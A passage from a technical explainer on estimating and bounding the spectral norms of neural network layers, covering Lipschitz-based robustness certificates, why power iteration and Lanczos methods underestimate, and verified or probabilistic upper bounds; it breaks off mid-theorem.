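# Spectral Norm Estimates for Neural Network Layers: Differentiable Estimates, Guaranteed Upper Bounds and Robustness Certificates

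## Spectral norms, Lipschitz constants and robustness certificates

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplication by matrices of learned weights, roughly one per layer, so the layers' spectral norms limit how much a small change in the input can grow by the time it reaches the output. This limit matters because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to change the class the network assigns them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", suggested computing the norm of every layer as a conservative measure of a network's instability.

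Researchers have since turned that measure into a proof technique. If a network can magnify a change to its input by at most some factor L, and the winning class leads its rivals by enough, then no change below a certain size can alter the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that this proof requires only a single run of the network, whereas deciding exactly whether a prediction is robust is NP-complete for common architectures. But the proof depends on L, which must be computed from the spectral norms, and the usual method slightly underestimates them.

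### Singular values and the stretching of a layer

The Euclidean length of a vector v, written ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Every matrix M has a singular value decomposition, which consists of a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, another such set in the output space, and singular values σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ … ≥ 0. M sends the i-th input vector to σi times the i-th output vector.

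To find the unit vector that M lengthens most, write a unit vector v as a combination of the input directions with coefficients c1, c2 and so on, whose squares add up to 1. Since the output directions are perpendicular, Pythagoras gives

‖Mv‖² = σ1²c1² + σ2²c2² + …

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the squared singular values. Its maximum is σ1², which it reaches when v points along the first direction. So the spectral norm is the largest singular value, σ1.

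The 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.99 has singular values 1 and 0.99, so its spectral norm is 1. It maps the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.792), which has length about 0.9936. No unit vector maps to a vector longer than 1, and only those along the first axis reach length 1. Trying unit vectors therefore approximates the spectral norm from below.

The corresponding quantity for functions in general is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs. A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a fixed vector of biases. The biases cancel when one output is subtracted from another, so the outputs at x and x′ differ by W(x − x′). Since x − x′ can be any nonzero vector, the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, which is its spectral norm σ1. Convolutional layers,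 the standard layers for images, are also linear, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states the result for both kinds of layer.

The activation function between linear layers is most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. The distance stays the same if both are positive, shrinks to zero if both are negative, and shrinks if they have opposite signs, because the negative one moves up to zero. When ReLU is applied to two vectors, no coordinate of their difference grows in absolute value, so the length of the difference doesn't grow either, and ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1.

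The Lipschitz constant of an activation function depends on the function. Luo and colleagues give 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU. The bound for a twelve-layer GELU network must therefore include a factor of about 4.3 in addition to the product of the spectral norms. Dot-product attention, the core of transformer models, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so the argument does not apply to it.

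### The product bound

If f magnifies distances by at most Lip(f), and g by at most Lip(g), then applying g after f magnifies them by at most Lip(g)·Lip(f). Repeating the step through a network of n linear layers with ReLU between them gives

L = σ1(W1) · σ1(W2) · … · σ1(Wn),

and the network's true Lipschitz constant is at most L. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as arguably the most popular bound for large networks in practice, and also as one that can be overly conservative. A small case shows why. Let the first layer stretch one coordinate by 10 and shrink the other to a tenth, and let the second layer do the reverse. Each has spectral norm 10, so the product is 100, yet the two matrices together leave every vector as it was. The product bound assumes that the worst direction leaving each layer lines up with the worst direction entering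 the next.

There is no efficient way to avoid this, because computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) points out. How loose the bound is depends on the training. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) reports a bound for a conventionally trained image classifier that was 39.9 times the steepest slope a search found. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds the product bound to the training objective, so that training would favour a small bound. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the resulting bound was 15.8, and a search showed that the true constant was at least 11.0. For a conventionally trained network on the same data, the bound was of the order of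 ten million.

### The certificate

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin over a rival class is the predicted class's score minus the rival's. Suppose the margin, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant at most L. Then moving the input by a distance of at most ε lowers the margin by at most L·ε, so if

margin > L·ε

the margin stays positive and the rival cannot overtake. When the inequality holds for every rival class, each with its own L, the input is robust at radius ε: every input within distance ε gets the same prediction.

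The constant L for a pair of classes comes almost directly from the product bound. Let p and q be the rows of the last weight matrix that produce the scores of the predicted class and its rival, and let z be the vector entering the last layer. Apart from biases, the margin is the dot product of p − q with z, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it changes by at most ‖p − q‖ times the norm of the change in z. So L is ‖p − q‖ times the product of the spectral norms of all the earlier layers. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote this derivation and the code that implements it in a form that a program verifier could check.

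A simpler form needs only a single constant L for the whole vector of scores. The difference between two scores is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has +1 in one place, −1 in another and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so a change of length ‖δ‖ in the input moves the margin by at most √2·L·‖δ‖. The prediction therefore holds for every change smaller than

margin / (√2·L),

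where the margin is now the one over the runner-up. This distance is a certified radius. With a margin of 1.2 and L = 2 it is about 0.424.

Tsuzuku and colleagues set out both forms. The per-class form is never worse, because ‖p − q‖ is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the last layer, and it is often better. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) bounds each difference of scores directly through the entire network. If only L is known, though, the √2 form cannot be improved. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves this by describing a function with the same constant for which a change of exactly the certified length lowers the top score by half the margin and raises the runner-up by the same amount, producing a tie.

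A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. A sound certifier can still certify a misclassified input, because the network may give the same wrong answer for every nearby input. Certifiers are therefore usually judged by verified robust accuracy (VRA), the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies at a given radius. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) includes a test on a particle-physics task. In real arithmetic, the certifier certified 82.88% of the inputs, but the network classified only 71.91% correctly, and the VRA was 62.69%.

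If the certifier is sound, VRA is a lower limit on the share of inputs that the network classifies both correctly and robustly. Attacks give an upper limit, since an input on which an attack succeeds is not robust. For their CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues reported 77.0% ordinary accuracy, 69.2% accuracy under attack and 58.4% VRA at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. The true robust accuracy would lie between the last two figures, provided that the L used to compute the VRA really was an upper bound.

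### Which way the error goes

Every certified radius has L in the denominator, so if L is too high, the computed radius is smaller than it could have been. The certificate is still valid, because if no change below 0.6 can alter the prediction, then no change below 0.4 can either. Tsuzuku and colleagues write this as a chain of inequalities. Leaving out the factor √2, the margin divided by an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most the margin divided by the true constant, which is at most the size of the smallest successful perturbation. Looseness anywhere in the chain only reduces how much can be certified.

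If L is lower than the true Lipschitz constant, the computed radius can exceed the distance to the nearest adversarial example, in which case the certificate is false.

Small errors in the estimates for single layers compound because the layers' spectral norms are multiplied together. If each estimate in a 20-layer network is 2% below the true spectral norm, the product is 0.98 to the power 20, or 0.668, of its true value, and the certified radius comes out 1.5 times too large. The radius of 0.424 above becomes 0.635. With 50 layers, the radius would be 2.7 times too large. If each estimate were instead 2% too high, the radius for 20 layers would shrink to 0.67 of its proper size but remain valid.

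An inflated radius can still be valid, because the product bound usually has slack that may cover the underestimate. In a conventionally trained network where the bound is loose by a factor of 40, an underestimate by a factor of 1.5 would probably go unnoticed. But such networks have certified radii too small to be useful, and the training that makes the radii useful also reduces the slack. In the CIFAR-10 network of Leino and colleagues, the slack was at most 15.8/11.0, or about 1.44, which is less than the error in the 20-layer example.

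### Four properties of a method

Papers on spectral norms tend to describe a method as "accurate" or "efficient", and readers can easily infer more from those words than they mean. Delattre and colleagues compare methods by whether they give an upper bound, whether they are deterministic and how fast they converge, and they discuss separately whether the result is differentiable. A method can have some of these properties without the others.

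A method is differentiable if it provides a gradient with respect to the weights, which is needed to reduce the norm during training. It gives a guaranteed upper bound if its output is never below σ1. It converges if enough computation brings its output arbitrarily close to σ1, from above or below. It is deterministic if it always returns the same number for the same matrix.

Differentiability and being an upper bound are the two properties people most easily confuse, and three methods show the difference. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, has both. Its square equals σ1² + σ2² + …, which is at least σ1², and its gradient at any nonzero matrix M is M divided by the norm. Power iteration, the standard method in training code, repeatedly multiplies a random starting vector by the matrix and its transpose. It provides a usable gradient but approaches σ1 from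 below. The program by Tobler and colleagues computes its bound in exact fractions after training. It provides no gradient, but its result is never below σ1.

| Method | Differentiable | Never below σ1 | Converges to σ1 | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Power iteration | yes | no | yes | no |
| Exact fractions after training (Tobler and colleagues) | no | yes | yes, apart from a small tracked error | yes |

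The first row also shows why an upper bound is not enough by itself. For the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.99, the Frobenius norm is 1.407, about 41% too high, and extra computation cannot improve it. The gap is much wider on real networks. Murray found that the Frobenius norm and a similar closed formula overestimated the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16, and the product over the layers by a factor between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, which is too loose for any useful certificate. Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces a matrix by its transpose times itself, starts from the Frobenius norm and produces upper bounds that converge to the spectral norm.

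Training and certification can use different methods to estimate the spectral norm. A low estimate during training affects only which weights the optimiser ends up with, and the certificate applies to those final weights regardless of how they were found. Leino and colleagues make this point about their own training method, which runs only a few steps of power iteration per update and starts each time from the previous vector. They write that this method may not give an upper bound, but that this does no harm as long as a true upper bound is computed after training. Tobler and colleagues likewise use an estimate during training and compute an upper bound afterwards. A certificate that uses the training estimate directly is not guaranteed to hold, because the estimate may be too low.

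### Three questions to ask of a claimed bound

Neither a proof of convergence nor close agreement with a reference value shows that an estimate is an upper bound on the spectral norm σ1, since an estimate can be very close to σ1 and still be below it.

The spectral norm of a convolutional layer is the norm of the matrix it applies to an image. This matrix is far larger than the small kernel of weights the layer stores, and it depends on how the layer treats the image's borders. Wrapping around (circular padding) and adding zeros (zero padding) give different matrices with different norms. Some training methods instead flatten the kernel into a small matrix and take the spectral norm of that. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that this norm is at most the norm of the convolution, so even an exact computation of it can underestimate the layer's norm.

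The derivations above assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. Murray distinguishes two resulting problems. Rounding in the certifier's own computation can push a bound that is valid in exact arithmetic below the norm, and rounding in the network makes its outputs differ from those of the function that the proof describes.

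## Why power iteration gives a lower estimate

Power iteration looks for a vector that the matrix stretches a lot and measures how much the matrix stretches it. This estimate never exceeds the spectral norm. It often gets close within a modest number of steps, but it can remain below the norm for hundreds of steps while appearing to have converged.

An eigenvector of a square matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the scale factor is the eigenvalue. WᵀW rescales the i-th input direction of W by σi², so its largest eigenvalue is σ1². *Randomized matrix computations* (2024) points out that, by Abel's theorem, no finite number of arithmetic operations can produce the largest eigenvalue of a matrix in general, so some approximation is unavoidable. Standard routines get as close as the computer's arithmetic allows, but according to Luo and colleagues they take on the order of m³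 operations for an m×m matrix. Power iteration needs less computation because it only multiplies vectors by W and Wᵀ. Deep-learning software can already compute both products without building the layer's full matrix, even for convolutions.

### The algorithm and its lower bound

The method dates from the early twentieth century. For a weight matrix W it runs as follows:

1. Draw a random vector and divide it by its length, which gives a unit vector v.
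2. Compute Wv and divide it by its length. Call the result u.
3. Compute Wᵀu and divide it by its length. The result is the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, or until the estimate stops changing.
5. Return ‖Wv‖.

Whatever happens in the loop, the final v has length 1. The output ‖Wv‖ is therefore the factor by which W lengthens one particular unit vector. The spectral norm is the maximum of that factor over all unit vectors, so

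‖Wv‖ ≤ σ1.

This proof holds for any number of steps and any starting vector. The estimate equals σ1 only if v lies along the top direction, or within the span of several directions that share the value σ1. Some implementations instead return the dot product of a unit vector u with Wv. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that number is at most ‖Wv‖, so it is also at most σ1.

Averaging several runs does not cancel the error, because no run overestimates the spectral norm. The largest output is the most accurate, but it is still a lower bound. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) notes more generally that there is no straightforward way to construct an unbiased estimator of the largest eigenvalue.

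A lower bound can still refute a claimed upper bound. If a developer says that a layer has spectral norm at most 1 and power iteration returns 1.02, the developer is wrong. If it returns 0.98, the norm could still be above 1.

### How fast the estimate rises

Write the starting vector as a combination of the input directions of W, with coefficients c1, c2 and so on. One pass through steps 2 and 3 multiplies the i-th coefficient by σi² and then rescales the whole vector. After k passes the coefficients are in proportion to ciσi²ᵏ, so

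estimate² = (c1²σ1⁴ᵏ⁺² + c2²σ2⁴ᵏ⁺² + …) / (c1²σ1⁴ᵏ + c2²σ2⁴ᵏ + …).

This is a weighted average of the squared singular values. Each pass moves weight towards the larger ones, so the estimate never falls from one step to the next. Let ρ = σ2/σ1. Once the top direction dominates, the shortfall is approximately

1 − estimate²/σ1² ≈ (c2/c1)² · (1 − ρ²) · ρ⁴ᵏ.

Each further step multiplies the error by ρ⁴. If σ2 is half of σ1 (ρ = 0.5), the error shrinks sixteenfold per step. If ρ is 0.99, it shrinks by about 4% per step, and if ρ is 0.999, by about 0.4%. *Randomized matrix computations* proves the corresponding result for eigenvalues and stresses that this rate holds only after enough steps. Luo and colleagues give the error after T steps as of order ρᵀ, which is also true but more pessimistic.

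Neither expression says when the fast phase begins. That depends on c1, the component of the starting vector along the top direction.

### The starting vector and near-equal singular values

If c1 is exactly zero, it stays zero, and the iteration converges to the largest singular value among the directions along which the starting vector has a nonzero component. The usual remedy is to start from a random vector. A vector drawn from a normal distribution has a nonzero component along every direction with probability 1, so power iteration converges to σ1 with probability 1.

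However, this holds only in the limit, and in high dimensions a nonzero component is usually very small. The squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, so a random unit vector with n entries typically has a component of about 1/√n in any given direction, or 0.01 for a layer with 10,000 inputs. The random start also makes the output vary from run to run, which Delattre and colleagues consider one of the method's drawbacks.

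When the largest singular values are nearly equal, power iteration is slow to isolate the top direction, because each step separates it only slightly from its neighbours. But their closeness also limits the error in the estimate. If v is spread over directions whose singular values all lie within 1% of σ1, the estimate is also within 1% of σ1. If σ1 and σ2 are equal, v never settles on one of the two directions, but this doesn't make the estimate less accurate.

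This trade-off yields an error bound that assumes nothing about the singular values. For a matrix with n columns and a normally distributed start, *Randomized matrix computations* shows that the average relative error in σ1² after k steps is at most

(1 + ln √(2n) + ln k) / k.

With 1,000 columns, the bound on the relative error is about 9.4% after 100 steps, and getting it down to 1% takes nearly 1,200 steps. After five steps, a common setting in training code, the bound is 128%, which is uninformative because the relative error can never exceed 100%. If there is a gap between σ1 and σ2, a second bound applies, √(2n) · ρ²ᵏ, which falls exponentially. For 1,000 columns and ρ = 0.99, it takes about 191 steps just to drop below 100%.

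Both results are averages over the random start, so a particular run can do worse.

### A worked example

In the earlier example of the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.99, the starting vector v = (0.01, 0.99995) has a component of 0.01 along the first axis, the top direction. A random starting vector for a 2×2 matrix has only about a 0.6% chance of having a component that small or smaller, but 0.01 is typical for a layer with 10,000 inputs.

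Before rescaling, each step leaves the first coefficient unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.99² = 0.9801. The second coefficient starts about 100 times larger, so the two are equal in size after ln(100)/ln(1/0.9801), or about 230, steps.

| Steps | Share of v's squared length along the top direction | Estimate | Change at the next step | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9900010 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
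| 10 | 0.00015 | 0.9900015 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 0.0055 | 0.9900557 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 230 | 0.51 | 0.9951027 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 447 | 0.9998 | 0.9999984 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

After 10 steps the estimate is about 0.9900015, which is 1% too low, and it changes by only about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per step. A program that stops when the change falls below one millionth would have stopped after the first step. Neural networks commonly run in 32-bit floating point, where neighbouring numbers just below 1 are also about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the estimate would hardly appear to change.

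At step 447 the change per step is again 6 × 10⁻⁸, but now the estimate is within two millionths of the true norm. A stopping test based only on the change cannot distinguish this near-convergence from the earlier point, when the estimate had barely started rising because the component along the top direction was still too small to affect the average much. A stricter tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because the early changes are proportional to the square of the starting component. With a component of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, they would be about 10,000 times smaller.

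In a 20-layer network, an error of 1% in every layer would make the certified radius 1.22 times too large.

The 1% error is specific to this matrix. A wider gap between the top two singular values makes the false plateau lower and shorter. With the same starting vector and a second singular value of 0.9, the estimate would begin 10% too low, and the component along the top direction would equal the component along the second after about 22 steps. With a second singular value of 0.7, five steps give an estimate of 0.739, which is 26% too low.

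### Why a small residual does not help

Numerical programs often check an eigenvalue by its residual, which measures how far the vector is from being an eigenvector. If s is the estimate, the residual is the length of

WᵀWv − s²v.

Along the i-th input direction, this vector has a component equal to σi² − s² times the corresponding coefficient of v. The squared coefficients of v add up to 1, so the squared residual is a weighted average of (σi² − s²)². An average cannot be smaller than its smallest term, so at least one squared singular value differs from s² by at most the residual.

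This guarantee doesn't identify which squared singular value is close to s². After 10 steps in the example, the residual is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and s² is about 0.980103. The squared singular value 0.99² = 0.9801 is within the residual of s², but the squared spectral norm is 1, and its distance from s² is about 80 times the residual.

The residual grows about fortyfold between step 10 and step 230, even though the estimate is improving, because by step 230 v is a nearly even mixture of the two directions and so is far from being an eigenvector. The residual shrinks only after that. If the iteration starts at (0, 1), the residual is exactly zero at every step and the estimate stays at 0.99.

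Concluding that s is close to σ1 also requires knowing that no larger singular value exists, and nothing the iteration computes establishes this.

### Lanczos methods

Power iteration keeps only the latest vector, while the Lanczos method, a standard refinement from 1950, uses every vector computed so far. After k steps, it finds the unit vector that W lengthens most among all linear combinations of v, WᵀWv, (WᵀW)²v and so on up to (WᵀW)ᵏv.

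The Lanczos combinations include the vector that power iteration would reach, so with the same start and number of steps, the Lanczos estimate is at least as high, and usually much higher. A combination of powers of WᵀW is a polynomial in WᵀW, and a well-chosen polynomial can suppress the contributions of all the smaller singular values far more strongly than a single power does. When the gap between σ1 and σ2 is small, the number of steps Lanczos needs grows roughly with the inverse square root of the gap, while the number power iteration needs grows with the inverse of the gap.

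The Lanczos method keeps its advantage over power iteration even if nothing is known about the gap. *Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method* (2020) proves a bound on the relative error that shrinks as the inverse square of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors. For 1,000 columns and 100 steps, its bound on the average error is about 1.3%, compared with 9.4% for power iteration.

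But the Lanczos estimate is still the largest stretch over only some unit vectors, while σ1 is the largest over all of them, so the estimate also approaches the norm from below. On the example matrix, the Lanczos method finds σ1 exactly after one step from (0.01, 0.99995), because v and WᵀWv together span the whole plane. Like power iteration, though, it can miss σ1 entirely. From (0, 1) it never leaves the second axis and returns 0.99.

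### What recent surveys say about the error

In their July 2026 survey, Luo and colleagues call power iteration "the standard way" to estimate the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer, and recommend it because it is differentiable. They give its error as the absolute difference between σ1 and the estimate. This is correct, but an absolute difference doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low, and they don't mention in their account of the method that the estimate never exceeds σ1. Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), which includes the survey as a chapter, presents the method in the same way.

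Near the end of their October 2026 tutorial, in a passage on the soundness of certificates, Brau and colleagues explain that power iteration converges from below, so stopping it early inflates the certified radius. Their earlier passage on spectral normalisation, which divides a layer's weights by a power-iteration estimate, has no such warning. They list spectral normalisation among constructions that they say keep the layer's Lipschitz constant at most 1 for every choice of parameters. A reader who consults the tutorial only to build a network could easily miss the problem.

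Papers on certification tend to be more explicit. Delattre and colleagues warn that power iteration can give a "harmful lower bound", and in their measurements it had not converged after 2,000 steps. Yet they use 100 steps of a convolutional version as the reference value for zero-padded layers, saying this is enough to ensure convergence. On the example matrix, 100 steps from the starting vector above give 0.99006. People tend to assume that power iteration is sound, but Tobler and colleagues write that, "perhaps surprisingly", it does not guarantee soundness.

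Part of the confusion may come from the product bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* says that power iteration can compute this bound efficiently. But the product of the power-iteration estimates is at most the product of the true norms and can fall below the network's Lipschitz constant.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) relies on this assumption in a proof. It estimates the norm of each convolution kernel with either an exact Fourier calculation or five steps of power iteration, and if the estimate exceeds 1, it divides the kernel by the estimate plus one millionth. A proposition states that the rescaled layer has norm at most 1 in either case, but this does not follow for the five-step version. For example, if a matrix has singular values 2 and 1.4 and the starting vector has a component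 of 0.01 along the top singular direction, the rescaled matrix would have a norm of about 1.35.

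## Checking a candidate bound, and bounds that hold with high probability

Two formulas give upper bounds on the spectral norm of a matrix M from its entries, without iteration or a starting vector. One is the Frobenius norm. Entry i of Mv is the dot product of row i with v. If v has length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the absolute value of this entry is at most the length of row i. Summing the squared entries of Mv then shows that ‖Mv‖² is at most the sum of the squared entries of M, which is the squared Frobenius norm.

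The other formula uses absolute values. Let R be the largest row sum of absolute values and C the largest column sum. Splitting |mᵢⱼvⱼ| into √|mᵢⱼ| times √|mᵢⱼ|·|vⱼ| and applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives

(Mv)ᵢ² ≤ (Σⱼ |mᵢⱼ|) · (Σⱼ |mᵢⱼ|vⱼ²) ≤ R · Σⱼ |mᵢⱼ|vⱼ².

Summing this over all rows multiplies each vⱼ² by the sum of column j, which is at most C. So ‖Mv‖² ≤ RC‖v‖², and σ1 ≤ √(RC).

For the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.99, R and C are both 1, so this second bound is exact, while the Frobenius norm is 1.407. Both bounds are loose for wide layers. For example, an n×n matrix with perpendicular rows and entries that are all ±1/√n preserves the length of every vector, so its spectral norm is 1. Both formulas give √n, which is 32 for a width of 1,024.

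Rump (2011), in *Verified Bounds for Singular Values, in Particular for the Spectral Norm*, notes that both formulas overestimate by a factor of √n in the worst case, and typically by a factor close to √n/2 in numerical tests. Murray's image and particle-physics networks have hidden layers of 128 to 1,024 neurons, for which √n/2 is 5.7 to 16. This fits the factors of 4 to 16 that Murray measured.

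Rump also describes how power iteration can give upper bounds when a matrix B has no negative entries. For every vector x with positive entries, σ1(B)² is at most the largest of the ratios (BᵀBx)ᵢ/xᵢ, and power iteration from a vector of ones lowers this bound step by step. Replacing a layer's weights by their absolute values cannot reduce its norm, so the method gives an upper bound for any layer. But it ignores cancellation between positive and negative weights, and for the matrix with entries ±1/√n it gives √n again.

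### Guessing a value and checking it

A power-iteration estimate proves nothing about how large the norm could be, but it is a good guess, and a separate calculation can check it. Raise the estimate slightly, call the result s, and form the matrix

s²I − WᵀW,

where I is the identity matrix. Its eigenvalues are s² − σi², one for each singular value of W (and s² itself in any direction that W sends to zero). All of them are positive exactly when s is greater than σ1. A symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive is called positive definite, so the question is whether s²I − WᵀW is positive definite.

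Cholesky factorisation tests whether a symmetric matrix B is positive definite without computing any eigenvalues. The algorithm tries to write B as GᵀG, where G has zeros below its diagonal and positive numbers on it. It works through B row by row, checking the current diagonal entry, called the pivot. If the pivot is zero or negative, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it takes the pivot's square root and subtracts that row's contribution from the rest of the matrix. If it finishes, then vᵀBv = ‖Gv‖², which is positive for every nonzero v, so B is positive definite. In exact arithmetic, it finishes exactly when B is positive definite. For the matrix built from the candidate bound s, success therefore proves that σ1 < s, and failure proves that σ1 ≥ s.

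After 10 steps on the example matrix, power iteration gave 0.9900015. Raising this by 0.1% gives s = 0.9909915 and s² = 0.982064. The matrix to factorise is then diagonal, with entries

0.982064 − 1 = −0.017936 and 0.982064 − 0.9801 = 0.001964.

The first pivot is negative, so the check rejects the guess. Raising the estimate by 1% is not enough. Raising it by 1.1% gives s = 1.00089, and both pivots are then positive, which proves that 1.00089 is an upper bound. The check does not improve the estimate, but it shows how much the estimate has to be raised.

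The pivots of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries, so the subtraction matters only after we rotate the input axes of the example, here by 45 degrees. WᵀW then has 0.99005 twice on the diagonal and 0.00995 off it, and its largest eigenvalue is still 1. For s² = 0.995, both diagonal entries of s²I − WᵀW are positive, at 0.00495. But the second pivot is 0.00495 − 0.00995²/0.00495, or about −0.015, so the factorisation correctly fails for this s², which is below the largest eigenvalue.

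### Allowing for rounding

On a computer, both WᵀW and the factorisation contain rounding errors, so completing the factorisation does not yet prove the bound. Rump's method accounts for both sources of error. It computes WᵀW in interval arithmetic, which gives each entry a range guaranteed to contain the true value. The midpoints of these ranges form one matrix, and the half-widths form a second matrix whose entries are small and nonnegative. The norm of WᵀW is at most the sum of the norms of these two matrices. The ratio bound described above is enough for the half-width matrix, since even a large relative overestimate of its norm adds very little to the sum.

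The subtraction from s²I is rounded downward, so any rounding error lowers the diagonal and makes the check harder to pass. Rump relies on a theorem that if Cholesky finishes in floating point, the matrix's smallest eigenvalue can be below zero by at most a small amount that can be calculated in advance. The program subtracts this amount from the diagonal before factorising. If the factorisation then finishes, the original matrix is guaranteed to be positive definite. If it fails, the check is inconclusive because rounding may have caused the failure, and the user has to raise s and try again.

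Rump points out that the usual objection to forming WᵀW doesn't apply here. Numerical analysts usually avoid forming it because this squares the condition number, a measure of how strongly a calculation magnifies rounding errors. But the relevant condition number here is that of s²I − WᵀW, which is at most about 1/(2e) for any W if s is above the true norm by a fraction e. For e = 10⁻⁶ it is about 500,000, which double precision handles easily.

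Rump also gives methods that start from an approximate singular value decomposition and bound how far the computed factors are from being exact. These are accurate to about 13 digits, but the most direct of them takes around 39n³ operations for an n×n matrix, compared with 14n³/3 for the Cholesky check. On random 1,000×1,000 matrices, the Cholesky check took 1.14 times as long as Matlab's norm function, which gives no guarantee, and the slowest verified method took 11 times as long as Matlab's function.

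In one of Rump's tests, on a sparse 3,600×3,600 matrix, Matlab's power-iteration routine stopped at 1.272817 × 10⁸, about 0.03% below the verified value of 1.2731911 × 10⁸. The verified calculation took a fifth as long as Matlab's routine.

For a dense layer of width 1,000, computing a proven bound takes little longer than computing an unproven one. Wider layers are harder to check because the work grows with the cube of the width and the program must compute WᵀW explicitly. Sparsity helps only if WᵀW is also sparse. For one sparse matrix in Rump's tests, fewer than 6% of the entries were nonzero, but more than 91% of the entries of WᵀW were, and verification took 367 times as long as estimation.

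### Upper bounds from a random vector

A program that can only multiply by W and Wᵀ can also use a random starting vector to get an upper bound that holds with high probability. The estimate is far too low only when the starting vector has an unusually small component along the top singular direction, and the probability of that is easy to calculate for a random vector.

Let x have independent standard normal entries. Its component g along the top input direction of W is then also standard normal, and ‖Wx‖ is at least σ1|g|. So θ‖Wx‖ falls below σ1 only if |g| is less than 1/θ. The standard normal density is at most 1/√(2π), so this happens with probability at most √(2/π)/θ, or about 0.8/θ. With r independent vectors, θ times the largest of the r lengths ‖Wx‖ falls below σ1 only if the same happens for every vector, which has probability at most (0.8/θ)ʳ.

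*Finding structure with randomness* (2009) includes this result as a lemma. With ten vectors and a safety factor θ of about 8, the bound fails with probability at most 10⁻¹⁰, regardless of the layer's width.

However, the average of ‖Wx‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, so when many singular values are of similar size, the result is close to θ times the Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm itself is always an upper bound.

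*On the upper bounds for the matrix spectral norm* (Naumov, Rakhuba and colleagues, 2025) reduces the safety factor by combining ‖Wx‖ with the result of one power-iteration step from a second random vector. The power step is accurate when one singular value dominates, and ‖Wx‖ is large when none does, so they rarely both fail. With three multiplications and a 5% failure probability, the factor is 1.58, compared with 2.17 for the largest of three lengths ‖Wx‖.

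They describe the method as especially effective for the matrices that arise in deep learning, but their own test on a convolutional layer of a ResNet, a common image classifier, was discouraging. Every random estimator they compared returned more than 20 times the layer's spectral norm, while the Frobenius norm was only about 15 times the spectral norm.

### Why iteration shrinks the safety factor

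Repeated multiplication allows much smaller safety factors. Suppose power iteration starts from a random unit vector with component c1 along the top direction and multiplies it by W and Wᵀ in turn, 2k + 1 times in all, without rescaling. The final vector's component along the top direction has length |c1|σ1²ᵏ⁺¹, so the whole vector is at least that long.

Its length is also the product of the 2k + 1 factors by which the successive multiplications lengthened it. These factors never decrease, and the last one is the power-iteration estimate after k steps. The estimate raised to the power 2k + 1 is therefore at least |c1|σ1²ᵏ⁺¹, which gives

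σ1 ≤ estimate / |c1|^(1/(2k+1)).

Even a tiny c1 has little effect on the estimate when k is large. For a layer with n inputs, the probability that |c1| is below t is at most about 0.8√n · t, so the norm exceeds θ times the estimate with probability at most 0.8√n / θ²ᵏ⁺¹. Naumov and colleagues recount that Dixon proved an early bound of this kind in 1983, with the same factor of 0.8√n.

The Lanczos method does better still. Tropp (2021), in *Randomized Block Krylov Methods for Approximating Extreme Eigenvalues*, extends an analysis that Kuczyński and Woźniakowski published in 1992. For a single starting vector and no assumption about the eigenvalues, the theorem gives the following. Let M be a symmetric n×n matrix, let the starting vector have independent standard normal entries, and let ξ be the Lanczos estimate of the largest eigenvalue after k steps. For any ε between 0 and 1, the probability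 that ξ is too low by at least ε times the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M is at most

4√n · e^(−(2k+1)√ε).

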